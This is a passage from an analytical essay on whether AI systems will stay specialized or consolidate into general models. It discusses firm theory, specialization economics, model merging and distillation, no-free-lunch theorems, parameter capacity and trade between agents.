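These experiments are a poor test of specialization because they mostly combined stronger and weaker general-purpose models and included none fine-tuned for different subjects. A team with one model tuned on company filings and another on financial regulation might do better.

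### Why the work stays inside

The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market is costly. A buyer has to find a seller, learn the price and negotiate a contract, while an employer can tell an employee what to do next. But managing people becomes harder as a firm grows, so a firm expands until organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from someone else.

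For AI agents, Coase's comparison often favors the firm. Suppose a coordinating agent needs to have 50 company filings read. It can start another copy of itself and send it a paragraph of instructions. To hire an agent from another company, it would have to find one, judge its quality, agree on a price and decide how much confidential information to reveal. The outside agent would have to be better or cheaper by enough to justify the extra work and risk. Human firms often go to this trouble to get a skill that nobody on the staff has, but a general-purpose model often has the skill already.

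*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the growth of agent systems with that of firms, which also have economies and diseconomies of scale. Kim and colleagues measured some of the diseconomies. The rate of coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments, was 1.8 percent in teams with a coordinator and 12.4 percent in teams whose members also talked directly to each other.

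Even when a team of agents is hard to coordinate, a market isn't necessarily better, because agents with different owners would also have to exchange messages, agree on prices and decide whom to trust. A market is most useful when the buyer can make a short, standard request, such as for tomorrow's wind speed in Miami, or when the seller has something that a copy of the buyer's model lacks, such as private records.

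MAI-DxO involves both forms of organization. Microsoft arranges the five roles itself, but the model that played them in the 2025 tests came from OpenAI. The panel also improved the results of models from Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, so Microsoft could change suppliers. Providers compete to supply general ability, while the five simulated doctors never compete for work or pay each other.

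Internal specialization can therefore provide the productivity gain in the argument for many AI systems while removing the need for trade between owners.

### Services or a single system

MAI-DxO looks much like what Drexler forecast in 2019. It is a broad system that coordinates narrow roles, one of which criticizes the others, and people can read what each role contributed. Ngo expected such designs to lose to networks that work out their own internal organization. So far, Drexler has been right about the scaffold, where people write the roles, and Ngo has been right about the inside of a network, where training determines what the experts do. Researchers are still trying to describe how those experts divide the work.

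Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect intelligence to grow like a city rather than into one giant mind, and they cite the internal structure of AI systems as evidence. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate arguments between several points of view without being trained to, and that these arguments explain the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. They also describe agents that copy themselves, give the copies separate subtasks and combine the results.

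Their evidence is about how a system reasons, not who controls it. A debate inside DeepSeek-R1 takes place in one set of weights and ends when the model has its answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, but a single company could own such a collective. Evans and colleagues do want power to check power, but for that they propose separate AI systems for governments and companies, with explicitly different values. An internal debate doesn't supply those.

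Drexler's forecast and the unitary one both allow for internal structure, so counting roles or experts cannot decide between them. They differ on where the specialized ability is located. If Drexler is right, replacing the copies in a team with models trained separately for each role should improve the work at the same cost, and the advantage should last as general models get better. If the unitary view is right, one strong instance with the same tools, advice and budget should nearly match the team, and the remaining gap should shrink with each new model.

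The evidence so far leans toward the unitary view. MAI-DxO's panel helped weaker models more than o3, and Kim and colleagues' teams helped least where single agents already did well. But both studies used fixed tests, where gains must shrink as scores approach 100 percent. A better experiment would make the tasks harder as models improve and compare a single instance, a team of copies and a team of separately trained specialists at equal cost. If the team of copies beat the single instance but the specialists did no better than the copies, dividing the work would be worthwhile but would give developers no reason to build many distinct models.

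## Does the human reason to specialize survive when skills can be copied?

People specialize partly because nobody can copy a colleague's skill. An AI developer can copy a trained model, with everything it has learned, as easily as any other large file, so economists' conclusions about human specialization don't carry over unchanged to AI.

### Why identical people specialize

Becker and Murphy worked out how much identical workers gain from specializing. Making their product takes a whole range of tasks, and the team can't make up for neglecting one task by doing more of another. Workers divide the time they give a task between learning it and doing it. Leaving out a constant,

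output on a task = Hᵞ × (learning time)ᶿ × (working time)

H is general knowledge, such as science, which makes learning more productive. γ sets how strongly H does this, and θ sets how much extra learning adds to skill. If θ is 0.5, four times as much learning makes a worker twice as productive.

Whatever time a worker gives a task, output is highest when a fraction θ/(1 + θ) of it goes to learning, which is a third if θ is 0.5. In a team of n, each member takes 1/n of the tasks and can give each one n times as much time. Learning time and working time both grow n-fold, so the team's output grows as n¹⁺ᶿ. Dividing by n gives the output per head:

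y = A Hᵞ nᶿ

where A is a constant. With θ at 0.5, a team of four produces twice as much per head as a person who does everything alone.

Larger teams also have more misunderstandings, more shirking and more disputes over who gets what. Becker and Murphy therefore subtract a coordination cost from each member's output, and this cost rises with n. Suppose a person working alone produces 1 unit and the coordination cost is 0.1 × n. The best team then has 25 members, who each produce 5 units and lose 2.5 to coordination. If better general knowledge doubled everyone's productivity, the best team would have 100 members. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why specialization increases as knowledge grows. Probably no more than 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent in the United States by the time Becker and Murphy wrote. On this reasoning,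 AI systems should specialize even more than people do, because they draw on far more knowledge than any person.

Rosen (1983) argued in *Specialization and Human Capital* that people have an incentive to specialize because learning a skill takes the same investment however much they later use it. Suppose Japanese takes 2,000 hours to learn. A translator who uses it for 20,000 hours has studied for six minutes per hour of use. A lawyer who needs it for only 500 hours over a career would study for four hours per hour of use, and is better off hiring the translator.

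### When learning happens once

Now suppose a developer trains one model on every task and runs many copies of it. Each copy has all the skills before it starts work. If n copies divide the tasks among themselves, each spends longer on fewer tasks but gets no better at them, so output per copy doesn't depend on n. Becker and Murphy briefly consider this case. If the benefits don't depend on team size and coordination costs rise with it, the efficient "team" has one member.

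The table compares people with instances that are as good at every task as the specialists in a team of 25. People spend a third of their time learning, which the instances can spend producing, so each instance produces 7.5 units instead of 5.

| Team size | Output per person | Coordination cost | Net output per person | Output per instance | Net output per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
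| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 49 | 7 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

Copies may coordinate with less overhead than people do, but unless that overhead is zero, it is best for one instance to do a whole job by itself. A company can still run thousands of instances on separate jobs, or split an urgent job among several to finish it sooner.

Rosen's fixed cost doesn't disappear, but the developer pays it once for all the copies. Teaching the model Japanese is then worthwhile if all the instances together use it enough, so an instance that does legal work can know the language even if it translates one letter a year. Becker and Murphy mention that some people take degrees in both law and economics, which saves a lawyer and an economist the trouble of coordinating. Fewer people combine economics with medicine, because a medical degree costs much more. With a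 copied model, training in a second field adds almost nothing to the cost of each copy.

Copying can also remove the gains from trade. In the earlier example of two AI systems, A and B, running a second copy of A on B's hardware left no work for B, assuming the copy ran at full speed. If A needed four times as much hardware as B, the copy would finish only 1.5 translations an hour on that hardware, half as many as B, so B would still do the translations.

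### The dispute over sharing what AIs learn

Copying transfers a whole model. Passing a single skill between two models that have learned different things is harder, and in 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AIs would do it easily. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, Yudkowsky pointed out that AI programmers could not buy ready-made learned knowledge and plug it into their programs. He argued that if two AIs see an apple for the first time and each builds further ideas on its own concept of it, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". He expected that sharing the raw data and letting each AI learn from it again would usually be easier. AIs within one "code-clade", a family with common code, might be an exception, he thought, if their designers built them to trade learned knowledge.

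Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* that new technologies start out in many incompatible forms and then settle on one, as cars did after some early ones ran on steam. He thought that developers who shared standards could build on each other's improvements, and that loners who started from scratch would rarely beat them.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives this point to Hanson, because most developers settled on one network design, the transformer, and now routinely reuse what one model has learned in another. For example, they can adapt a language model to handle images without great difficulty. The verdict is fair, but the most direct kind of sharing, combining the weights of two models, works best when both come from the same base model, a condition close to Yudkowsky's exception.

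If Hanson is right that AIs will share skills, that also weakens his case for many specialized AIs. Yudkowsky summarized Hanson's view, warning that he might have it wrong, as a diverse population of AIs that are each competent only in special domains and widely trade knowledge and even skills. But people buy translations because they can't buy the ability to translate, and a legal AI that can buy that ability no longer needs a translator. If AIs can share abilities easily, they have less reason to trade services, unless the owner of an ability charges so much for it that buying one translation at a time is cheaper.

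### Combining skills by arithmetic

One way to combine the skills of several fine-tuned models is to do arithmetic on their weights. If W₀ stands for the base model's weights and Wᵢ for those of specialist i, the difference Wᵢ − W₀ is what training changed. Researchers call it a task vector. A developer can add all the changes to the base:

W = W₀ + λ Σ (Wᵢ − W₀)

The number λ sets how strongly to apply the changes. With N specialists, λ = 1/N gives the plain average of their weights.

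Suppose one weight is 0.20 in the base model. Training on mathematics raises it to 0.26, and training on law doesn't change it. Adding both changes to the base model gives 0.26, while averaging the two specialists gives 0.23 and loses half of the increase from mathematics. If training on law had lowered the weight to 0.14, the two changes would cancel and the merged weight would be 0.20 again. Newer merging methods try to reduce such conflicts. Adding or averaging weights is unlikely to work for two networks trained separately from scratch, because weights in the same position may serve different functions.

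Two experiments tested how much of the specialists' improvement a single model can keep. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and specialists in mathematics, following instructions and fixing software. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model and specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In the table, 0 percent means the single model is no better than the model the specialists started from, and 100 percent means it is as good, on average, as each specialist in its own subject.

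| Method | Ma and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average the weights | 33% | 33% |
| Add task vectors | 86% | 72% |
| Train one model on all subjects together | 88% | 49% |
| Train one model on the subjects in turn | 78% | – |
| Distill the specialists into one model | 94% | 36% |
| Distill them with a more even training budget | – | 83% |

Averaging kept about a third of the improvement in both experiments. Averaging cuts each of three changes to a third, so this is roughly the result one would expect if the benefits shrank in proportion, though the match may be a coincidence. Task vectors did much better, but unevenly. In Ma and colleagues' test, the merged model matched the specialist at following instructions but kept only 73 percent of the improvement in mathematics.

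### Specialists that exist only during training

The best results came from a form of distillation in which the student writes the answers and the specialists correct them:

1. The student answers a question, such as a mathematics problem.
2. The mathematics specialist goes through the answer and calculates how probable it would have made each possible token at each point.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its own probabilities closer to the specialist's.
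4. The student moves on to a question in another subject, which a different specialist corrects.

At each token, the training reduces

Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the specialist's. If the student gives "sine" 60 percent and "cosine" 40 percent, and the specialist gives them 10 and 90 percent, the sum is about 0.75. If the student moves to 20 and 80 percent, it falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the two agree. Because the student works from its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

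AI companies now use this approach for some of their main products. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a general-purpose model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an earlier version. DeepSeek fine-tuned copies of one base model to specialize in six domains, including mathematics, programming and searching the web as an agent, then trained the final model on examples the specialists wrote. The final model was at first only slightly worse than the specialists, and further training effectively closed the gap.

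*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the switch to having the student model write its own answers, with more than ten specialist models as teachers. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also distill several specialists into one model. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports a similar process for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni.

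Xiaomi applied the method to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. Ma and colleagues report that the combined model scored slightly higher than the relevant specialist on five of seven tests. It scored 2.2 points lower on a test of following instructions and 0.8 points lower on a test of fixing software.

These companies divide the learning among specialist models and then release one model that does all the work. Each specialist can have its own training method, and a failure in one subject doesn't affect the others. But running several specialists for customers is often too expensive, as Gao and colleagues note, so developers want a single model. The specialists have different weights, but they share a base model and an owner, and developers use them to train the model they release.

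*DeepSeek-V4* also describes how the main model took over the work of another specialist, the separate small model that chatbots often use for side jobs such as deciding whether to search the web. The small model has to process the conversation from the beginning because it can't reuse the main model's calculations. DeepSeek trained the main model to do these jobs itself when software adds a special marker to the conversation. Users wait less for an answer, and engineers have one fewer model to maintain.

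### Skills as files

Some skills can also spread as ordinary files, without changing the model's weights. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a format for such files. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, for a job such as filling in a company's expense forms. The agent first loads only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when it needs them.

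Because the instructions are text, a model with a different base can also follow them, which avoids the main limit on combining weights. But the instructions can only include what someone has managed to put into words. An experienced negotiator could list some useful rules and still be unable to explain how to tell when the other side is bluffing.

### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, imagines AI that can do almost anything a person can, and a firm that runs a million copies of its best engineer or duplicates a whole successful team. The firm could afford to give each copy the equivalent of a PhD in every relevant field, because the cost of training would be spread across thousands of copies. Patel gives this scenario only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right.

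Patel's imagined firm still has specialists, but a single mind creates them. At the top, an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, constantly makes specialized copies of itself and absorbs what they learn, much as DeepSeek does in training. Patel expects these copies to differ more in their functions and complex skills, which he thinks take up many parameters, than in their factual knowledge, which takes up few. A small language model already contains more information about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert knows.

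Patel also asks why such a firm would pay another firm's markup when it could copy the workers it needs. He expects firms to become much larger, but not necessarily to merge into one, because a firm that plans everything internally still needs profits and losses to learn when its plans are wrong. This is a reason to expect several firms, but not to expect each to have a different specialty.

### Knowledge that stays local

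Copying a model doesn't give the copy private information that the original lacked, such as a hospital's patient records. But it isn't obvious that such information favors narrow specialists.

*Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) models a firm in which only the worker doing a task sees the facts that bear on it. The firm loses money when a task is done in a way that doesn't suit those facts, or when tasks don't fit together. Workers can tell each other what they see, but their messages only sometimes get through. Dessein and Santos cite Kodak, where groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. Some groups improved their parts without telling the others, and the parts did not fit together.

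A firm can avoid this by making everyone follow a fixed plan, which ignores local facts, or by giving each worker a broader job. In the model, narrow jobs have only one advantage, which is that specialists do their tasks at lower cost. If workers are copies with the same skills, that advantage disappears, and it is best for one instance to do every task whose facts it can see. Private information can therefore produce many systems that know different things but each do a broad job. For example, a hospital with its own records could use one agent for diagnosis, scheduling and billing.

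Agents can also learn on the job by keeping notes, and two copies that spend a year at different companies will end up with very different notes. Patel expects firms to merge what the copies learn, much as Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from millions of drivers. But merging takes effort, and a customer may forbid it.

Unshared learning matters less when the copies start with more relevant training. Suppose an instance starts with shared training equivalent to 100 hours of practice on every task, and gains one more hour on each if it does the whole job itself. In a team of four, it would gain four hours on each of its own tasks. With θ at 0.5, specializing makes it better by a factor of √(104/101), or 1.5 percent. If the shared training is equivalent to only one hour, the gain is 58 percent. Specializing on the job therefore helps mainly where the shared training includes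 little relevant material, such as on a machine that only one factory has.

### Interference and limited context

Skills can also interfere with each other inside one model. When Ma and colleagues trained a model on one subject after another, it kept 98 percent of the specialist model's improvement in following instructions but only 57 percent of the improvement in mathematics. Its mathematics got worse while it learned to fix software. If such losses were large and unavoidable, a company would have good reason to keep its specialists separate.

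But some of what looks like interference comes from the way developers train the combined model. In Gao and colleagues' first attempt at distillation, the model did worst on instruction-following tasks. These made up 20 percent of the questions but only 1 percent of the tokens it learned from, because the answers were short. Disagreement between the specialists didn't seem to be the main problem. After the researchers balanced the training and made two related changes, the model kept 83 percent of the improvement, up from 36 percent.

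Both experiments combined only three overlapping skills, so they are weak evidence about combining hundreds. The specialists also started from the same model as the student. Ma and colleagues found this critical for stable training, and *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that results suffer when teacher and student are too different. A company would probably find it harder to absorb a rival's specialist than one of its own.

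Another limit is the context, the text that a model can take into account at one time. DeepSeek-V4 can handle a million tokens, which is far less than a large company's records. Two instances with the same skills may therefore have read different files, and an instance that switches jobs has to read new ones, much as Smith's workers lost time when they changed tasks. At $5 per million tokens, having an instance read 500,000 tokens of a company's code costs $2.50. It makes sense to give related questions to the instance that has already read the code, but any other copy could take over for another $2.50, while a human replacement might need months to learn it.

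### Owners who refuse to share

An owner can also stop others from copying a skill. Patel argues that when firms can copy labor cheaply, intellectual property will become more valuable. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers or run AI engineers who are just as good, but it still wouldn't have Tesla's driving model or the millions of hours of driving data behind it. A rival that can buy a model's answers may be able to distill part of its skill, but making a good copy takes many answers and may break the seller's terms.

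If the owner of A refuses to let anyone else run it, the owner of B cannot replace B with a copy of A, and trade between them is worthwhile again. But A's owner can still rent more hardware and run a second copy, so this protects B from replacement only while hardware is scarce or expensive, or while B has something A lacks. Secrecy can keep Tesla's driving model separate from General Motors', but it doesn't give a single company a reason to keep its models specialized by profession, such as a legal model and a medical model.

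## Do finite capacity and no-free-lunch results bring specialization back?

A company would have good reason to keep its legal and medical models separate if no single model could be excellent at both. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argued in February 2026 that broad systems face such a limit. They think an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

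They base this partly on a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, and partly on limited resources. A system with finite energy can do better at a few tasks by concentrating its energy on them, and tasks that share a network can interfere with each other. They see the same pattern in biology, where a generalist species has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

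They also concede that the system that folds both might match the protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending protein questions to a dedicated part of the network, as a mixture of experts does. Unlike an animal, which has the same beak for every meal, a network can use different weights for different tasks. One company can own all of those weights, so even if the paper's argument is right, it may not give anyone a reason to build separate systems.

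### What the theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A search algorithm here is a rule for choosing what to try next, given the results so far. In symbols,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where a and b are any two algorithms, m is the number of different options each has tried, d is a list of results, and both sums run over every possible problem f.

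Imagine a machine with a left and a right button, each of which either pays a prize or doesn't. There are four possible machines.

| Left button | Right button | Tries needed, starting left | Tries needed, starting right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | No prize | Never finds one | Never finds one |
| No prize | Prize | 2 | 1 |
| Prize | No prize | 1 | 2 |
| Prize | Prize | 1 | 1 |

Each strategy finds a prize on the first try with two of the machines, on the second try with one, and never with the fourth. Trying one button doesn't help predict whether the other pays. If the left button pays, two machines are still possible, and the right button pays on only one of them.

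The strategies stop being equal if some machines are more common than others. If left buttons pay 80 percent of the time and right buttons 50 percent, starting on the left is clearly better. In general, the probability that algorithm a gets the results d is

Σ P(d | f, m, a) × P(f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. An algorithm does well if it suits the problems that actually come up.

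The no-free-lunch theorem counts an algorithm's tries and ignores how long it takes to choose them, so it would hold even for a computer with unlimited computing power. Goldfeder and colleagues' point about finite energy is therefore a separate argument that needs its own evidence, although they present it as another way of framing the theorem.

A similar theorem applies to learning from examples. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, describe a rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but about 288 quintillion rules fit the three examples, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers. One that gives 9 is

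x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

where the result is the remainder after dividing by 19. If every rule is equally likely, no learner can do better than chance on a number it hasn't seen.

The assumption that all problems are equally likely undermines specialists as much as general systems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One uses whichever method did best in tests on held-back data, and the other uses whichever did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, they do equally well. If real problems were all equally likely, AlphaFold's past accuracy would be no reason to trust its prediction for the next protein. Anyone who chooses a specialist for its record is assuming that some problems are much more likely than others.

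### General or universal

LeCun had made a related argument in a podcast before the paper appeared. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he called human generality an illusion and cited chess, where people lack the memory and speed to explore many sequences of moves. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

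Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he claimed that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines (a Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any step-by-step calculation). He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

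Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could compute anything in theory, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

Both sides agree that a finite system can't be good at everything, and much of the remaining dispute is about what "general" means. A system could do every job that anyone pays for and still cover only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The size of that fraction matters little for the number of AI systems, because almost all possible problems are ones nobody would want solved. Even the 19-number example has about 2 × 10²⁴ possible rules, and almost all of them are lists of arbitrary answers.

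Instead of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at other useful tasks. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. This goal also fits a world with few systems, because one company could own such a learner and use it to produce every specialist.

### Why useful problems are unusual

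According to *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people often use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that researchers should concentrate on learning in specific domains. The paper objects to the theorem's assumption that all problems are equally likely. Under that assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

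*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling which option leads to which result, in any problem in the set, must produce a problem that is also in the set. Weather fails this test, because shuffling the temperatures on a map would put tropical heat next to Arctic cold. Igel and Toussaint think the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to pass it.

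*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that useful problems have data with low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. But at most one in 512 random strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real data compress easily, which means they contain patterns a learner can find.

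The researchers also found that neural networks favor simple patterns, even in data unlike the data they were designed for. They turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with each pixel standing for one entry, and used these images to train networks designed for photographs. The networks learned well, although neighboring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences with a simple rule, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, than to complex ones, and this tendency was stronger in larger versions of the model.

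Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in debates about how much to tailor a model to its problem. Wolpert would accept that real problems are not a uniform sample, but he points out that this alone doesn't show which algorithm to use, because the algorithm has to suit the problems that are common. The experiments with tables and number sequences are evidence that neural networks suit those problems. But the researchers trained a new network for each table, so the results show that one design can learn many subjects but don't show that one set of weights can hold them all.

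Ebtekar and colleagues ask what could beat an ideal general learner. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction with access to all the information its user already has. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. No real computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would need unlimited computing power. But the proof implies that a specialist's advantage over an ideal general learner with the same information would disappear, so any lasting advantage over real general models has to come from those models' limited resources.

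According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), any claim that a system can learn "in general" presupposes some range of tasks. Both camps can use this point, because the theorem doesn't limit how wide that range can be. It could be protein folding, or all the work that people do at a desk.

### Spreading a finite budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the energy for each approaches zero. But buyers want only a finite number of tasks done, and training for one task often helps with others.

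Suppose a developer spends a training budget T on 1,000 fields. A share s of the training helps with every field, and the rest helps only with the field it comes from. Each field then benefits from

T × (s + (1 − s) / 1,000)

while a specialist that spends T on one field benefits from all of it.

| Share that helps every field | Useful training per field, compared with a specialist | Budget the general model needs to match a specialist |
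|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,000 times as much |
| 10% | 10.1% | 9.9 times as much |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times as much |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1 times as much |

The argument from finite energy is as strong as it sounds only in the first row. If half of the training carries over, the general model can match 1,000 specialists with twice the training of one specialist. Adding more fields would hardly change this, because the useful training per field never falls below s × T.

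The share of skills that tasks have in common probably shrinks as performance rises, which helps the case for specialists at superhuman tasks. Beginners in law and chemistry both need to read well and reason about evidence, but the last improvement to an excellent protein predictor may depend only on knowledge of proteins. Mathematics is some evidence against this, because general models overtook Google DeepMind's specialized olympiad systems at a high level of skill, though the general models had some extra training in mathematics.

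### How much one model can hold

Even with an unlimited training budget, a model has a fixed number of parameters to store what it learns. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random token sequences. Random sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. If knowing a model's predictions lets someone write a 1,000-bit sequence in 400 bits, the model has stored 600 bits about it. The researchers kept adding data until the total number of stored bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 per parameter. Storing each parameter with twice as many digits barely raised the total.

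Other methods give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter, based on invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits when its models had to memorize random labels.

The next table applies these estimates to a model with a trillion parameters. For comparison, English Wikipedia has roughly 5 billion words, or about 30 gigabytes of plain text at six characters per word.

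| What the models memorized | Bits per parameter | Capacity of a trillion parameters | Equivalent in English Wikipedias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.78 | 98 gigabytes | 3 |
| Invented facts | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 8 |
| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | 15 |

The totals are extrapolations, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities had 6.9 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is about 146,000 times larger. Ordinary text is also far more predictable than random tokens, so a model could store more of it than the last column suggests.

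If 450 gigabytes were divided equally among 1,000 occupations, each would get 450 megabytes, enough for about 150 textbooks of half a million words each. The lowest estimate would still allow more than 30 textbooks per occupation. Occupations also share a lot of knowledge, which a model needs to store only once.

Obscure facts are a harder case. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a public database. A model of that size would have little room for anything else. But it can look up obscure facts, as a doctor looks up a rare drug, instead of storing them all in its weights.

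These measurements are of memorized information, and nobody knows how many bits it takes to be an excellent surgeon or negotiator. But a trillion parameters are enough for more than 10,000 networks the size of the 2020 AlphaFold, so a shortage of parameters isn't what prevents a general model from folding proteins as well as AlphaFold does.

A model that has filled its capacity may even generalize better. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual examples until their capacity ran out, then memorized less about each example and learned more reusable patterns. Limited capacity can thus push a model toward knowledge that helps with many tasks.

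### When tasks interfere

Negative transfer means that training on one task makes a model worse at another. For example, "gift" means a present in English and poison in German. If a very small model can store only one meaning for each word and trains on equal amounts of both languages, it will misread "gift" about half the time. Separate English and German models would both get it right. A somewhat larger model can use the surrounding words to tell which language it is reading, so separate models are no longer needed.

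The example suggests that interference should shrink as models grow, at least when limited capacity causes it. Goldfeder and colleagues mention two causes of negative transfer, competition for capacity and conflicting updates to shared weights, but they rely on a 2017 overview by Sebastian Ruder and give no measurements.

The two experiments on combining specialists provide some evidence that larger models suffer less interference. Each team trained one model on all of its three subjects together. Ma and colleagues' model kept 88 percent of the specialists' improvement, while Gao and colleagues' model, a tenth the size, kept 49 percent. But the experiments used different subjects and training methods, so size may not be the reason. When each team used its best form of distillation, the gap between the teams' results was only 11 points, so a low score for a combined model is weak evidence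 that its subjects are incompatible.

A company that keeps adding skills to an old model could also weaken its earlier ones. Ma and colleagues found that mathematical skill weakened when they taught the subjects one after another. Using separate models would avoid this, and so would training on a mixture of old and new material, though this would mean repeating some of the earlier training.

A single model may also reduce interference by handling different subjects in separate parts of its network. The Qwen model whose experts partly divided Hebrew from English may be an example, but the researchers did not test whether the languages would have interfered with each other without that division.

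### Capacity, data or computation

A specialist model may outperform a general one because it has more capacity for its subject, better data, or more computation for each answer. Only the capacity advantage is a direct reason to keep subjects in separate models.

Chess mainly requires computation, and LeCun's explanation for why people play it badly also applies to language models. Making a language model ten times larger would hardly increase the number of positions it can examine, but letting it run a chess engine solves the problem immediately.

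Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many planning problems become unmanageable in the worst case, and that an agent can avoid this by handling only a restricted kind of problem. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, can ignore everything except distances, loads and deadlines. Goldblum and colleagues note that a transformer spends a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from carrying out some very simple algorithms. These are good reasons to have narrow programs, but a general-purpose model can write a route planner or use an existing one, and the planner doesn't need any other knowledge or a separate owner.

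Predicting protein structures depends heavily on data, and giving a specialist ten times the energy wouldn't give it ten times as many measured proteins. Its developer could also add the existing measurements to a general model's training. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that a system would still benefit from focusing on proteins, even as its designers need to know less about them. They may be right, but AlphaFold doesn't prove it, because the system differs from a language model in data, design and output as well as focus.

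An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train a specialist and a general model with the same design, give both the same data on the specialist's subject, the same tools and the same computing time per answer, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. If the specialist's lead shrank as both models grew, the cause would probably be limited capacity, and larger general models would eliminate the lead. If the lead stayed the same or widened, particularly on tasks where both models were already better than people, specialization would have an advantage that larger models don't remove.

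Companies might notice such a change before researchers do. DeepSeek and Xiaomi each distill their specialist models into a single model. If the single models began to fall further behind the specialists with each generation, the companies would have a reason to sell the specialists instead.

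## Are AI systems already trading specialized services?

AI companies tend to merge the specialist models they own, but agents with different owners could still sell each other their skills. The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues relies on this possibility. They picture a network in which each job goes to the agent with the most skill or the best tools for it, and agents can buy skills they lack. Better coordination software might then turn this loose network into a generally capable one quite suddenly, and people might not notice at first.

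How strongly such trade supports the argument for many AI systems depends on what the seller has that the buyer lacks. In Tomašev and colleagues' example of a financial report, the coordinating agent relies on other agents to search, run code and extract figures from documents. Search and code execution are tools that the coordinator's owner could give it. Extracting figures is a skill, but general-purpose models can do that too.

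If the buyer's model could do the job equally well with the seller's data, tools, permissions and computing time, the seller wasn't supplying specialized intelligence, and the trade would make sense even if every agent ran the same model. The exception is that an agent might buy work it could do itself because a specialist charges less, as Tomašev and colleagues expect, though this depends on the specialist earning back its tuning costs.

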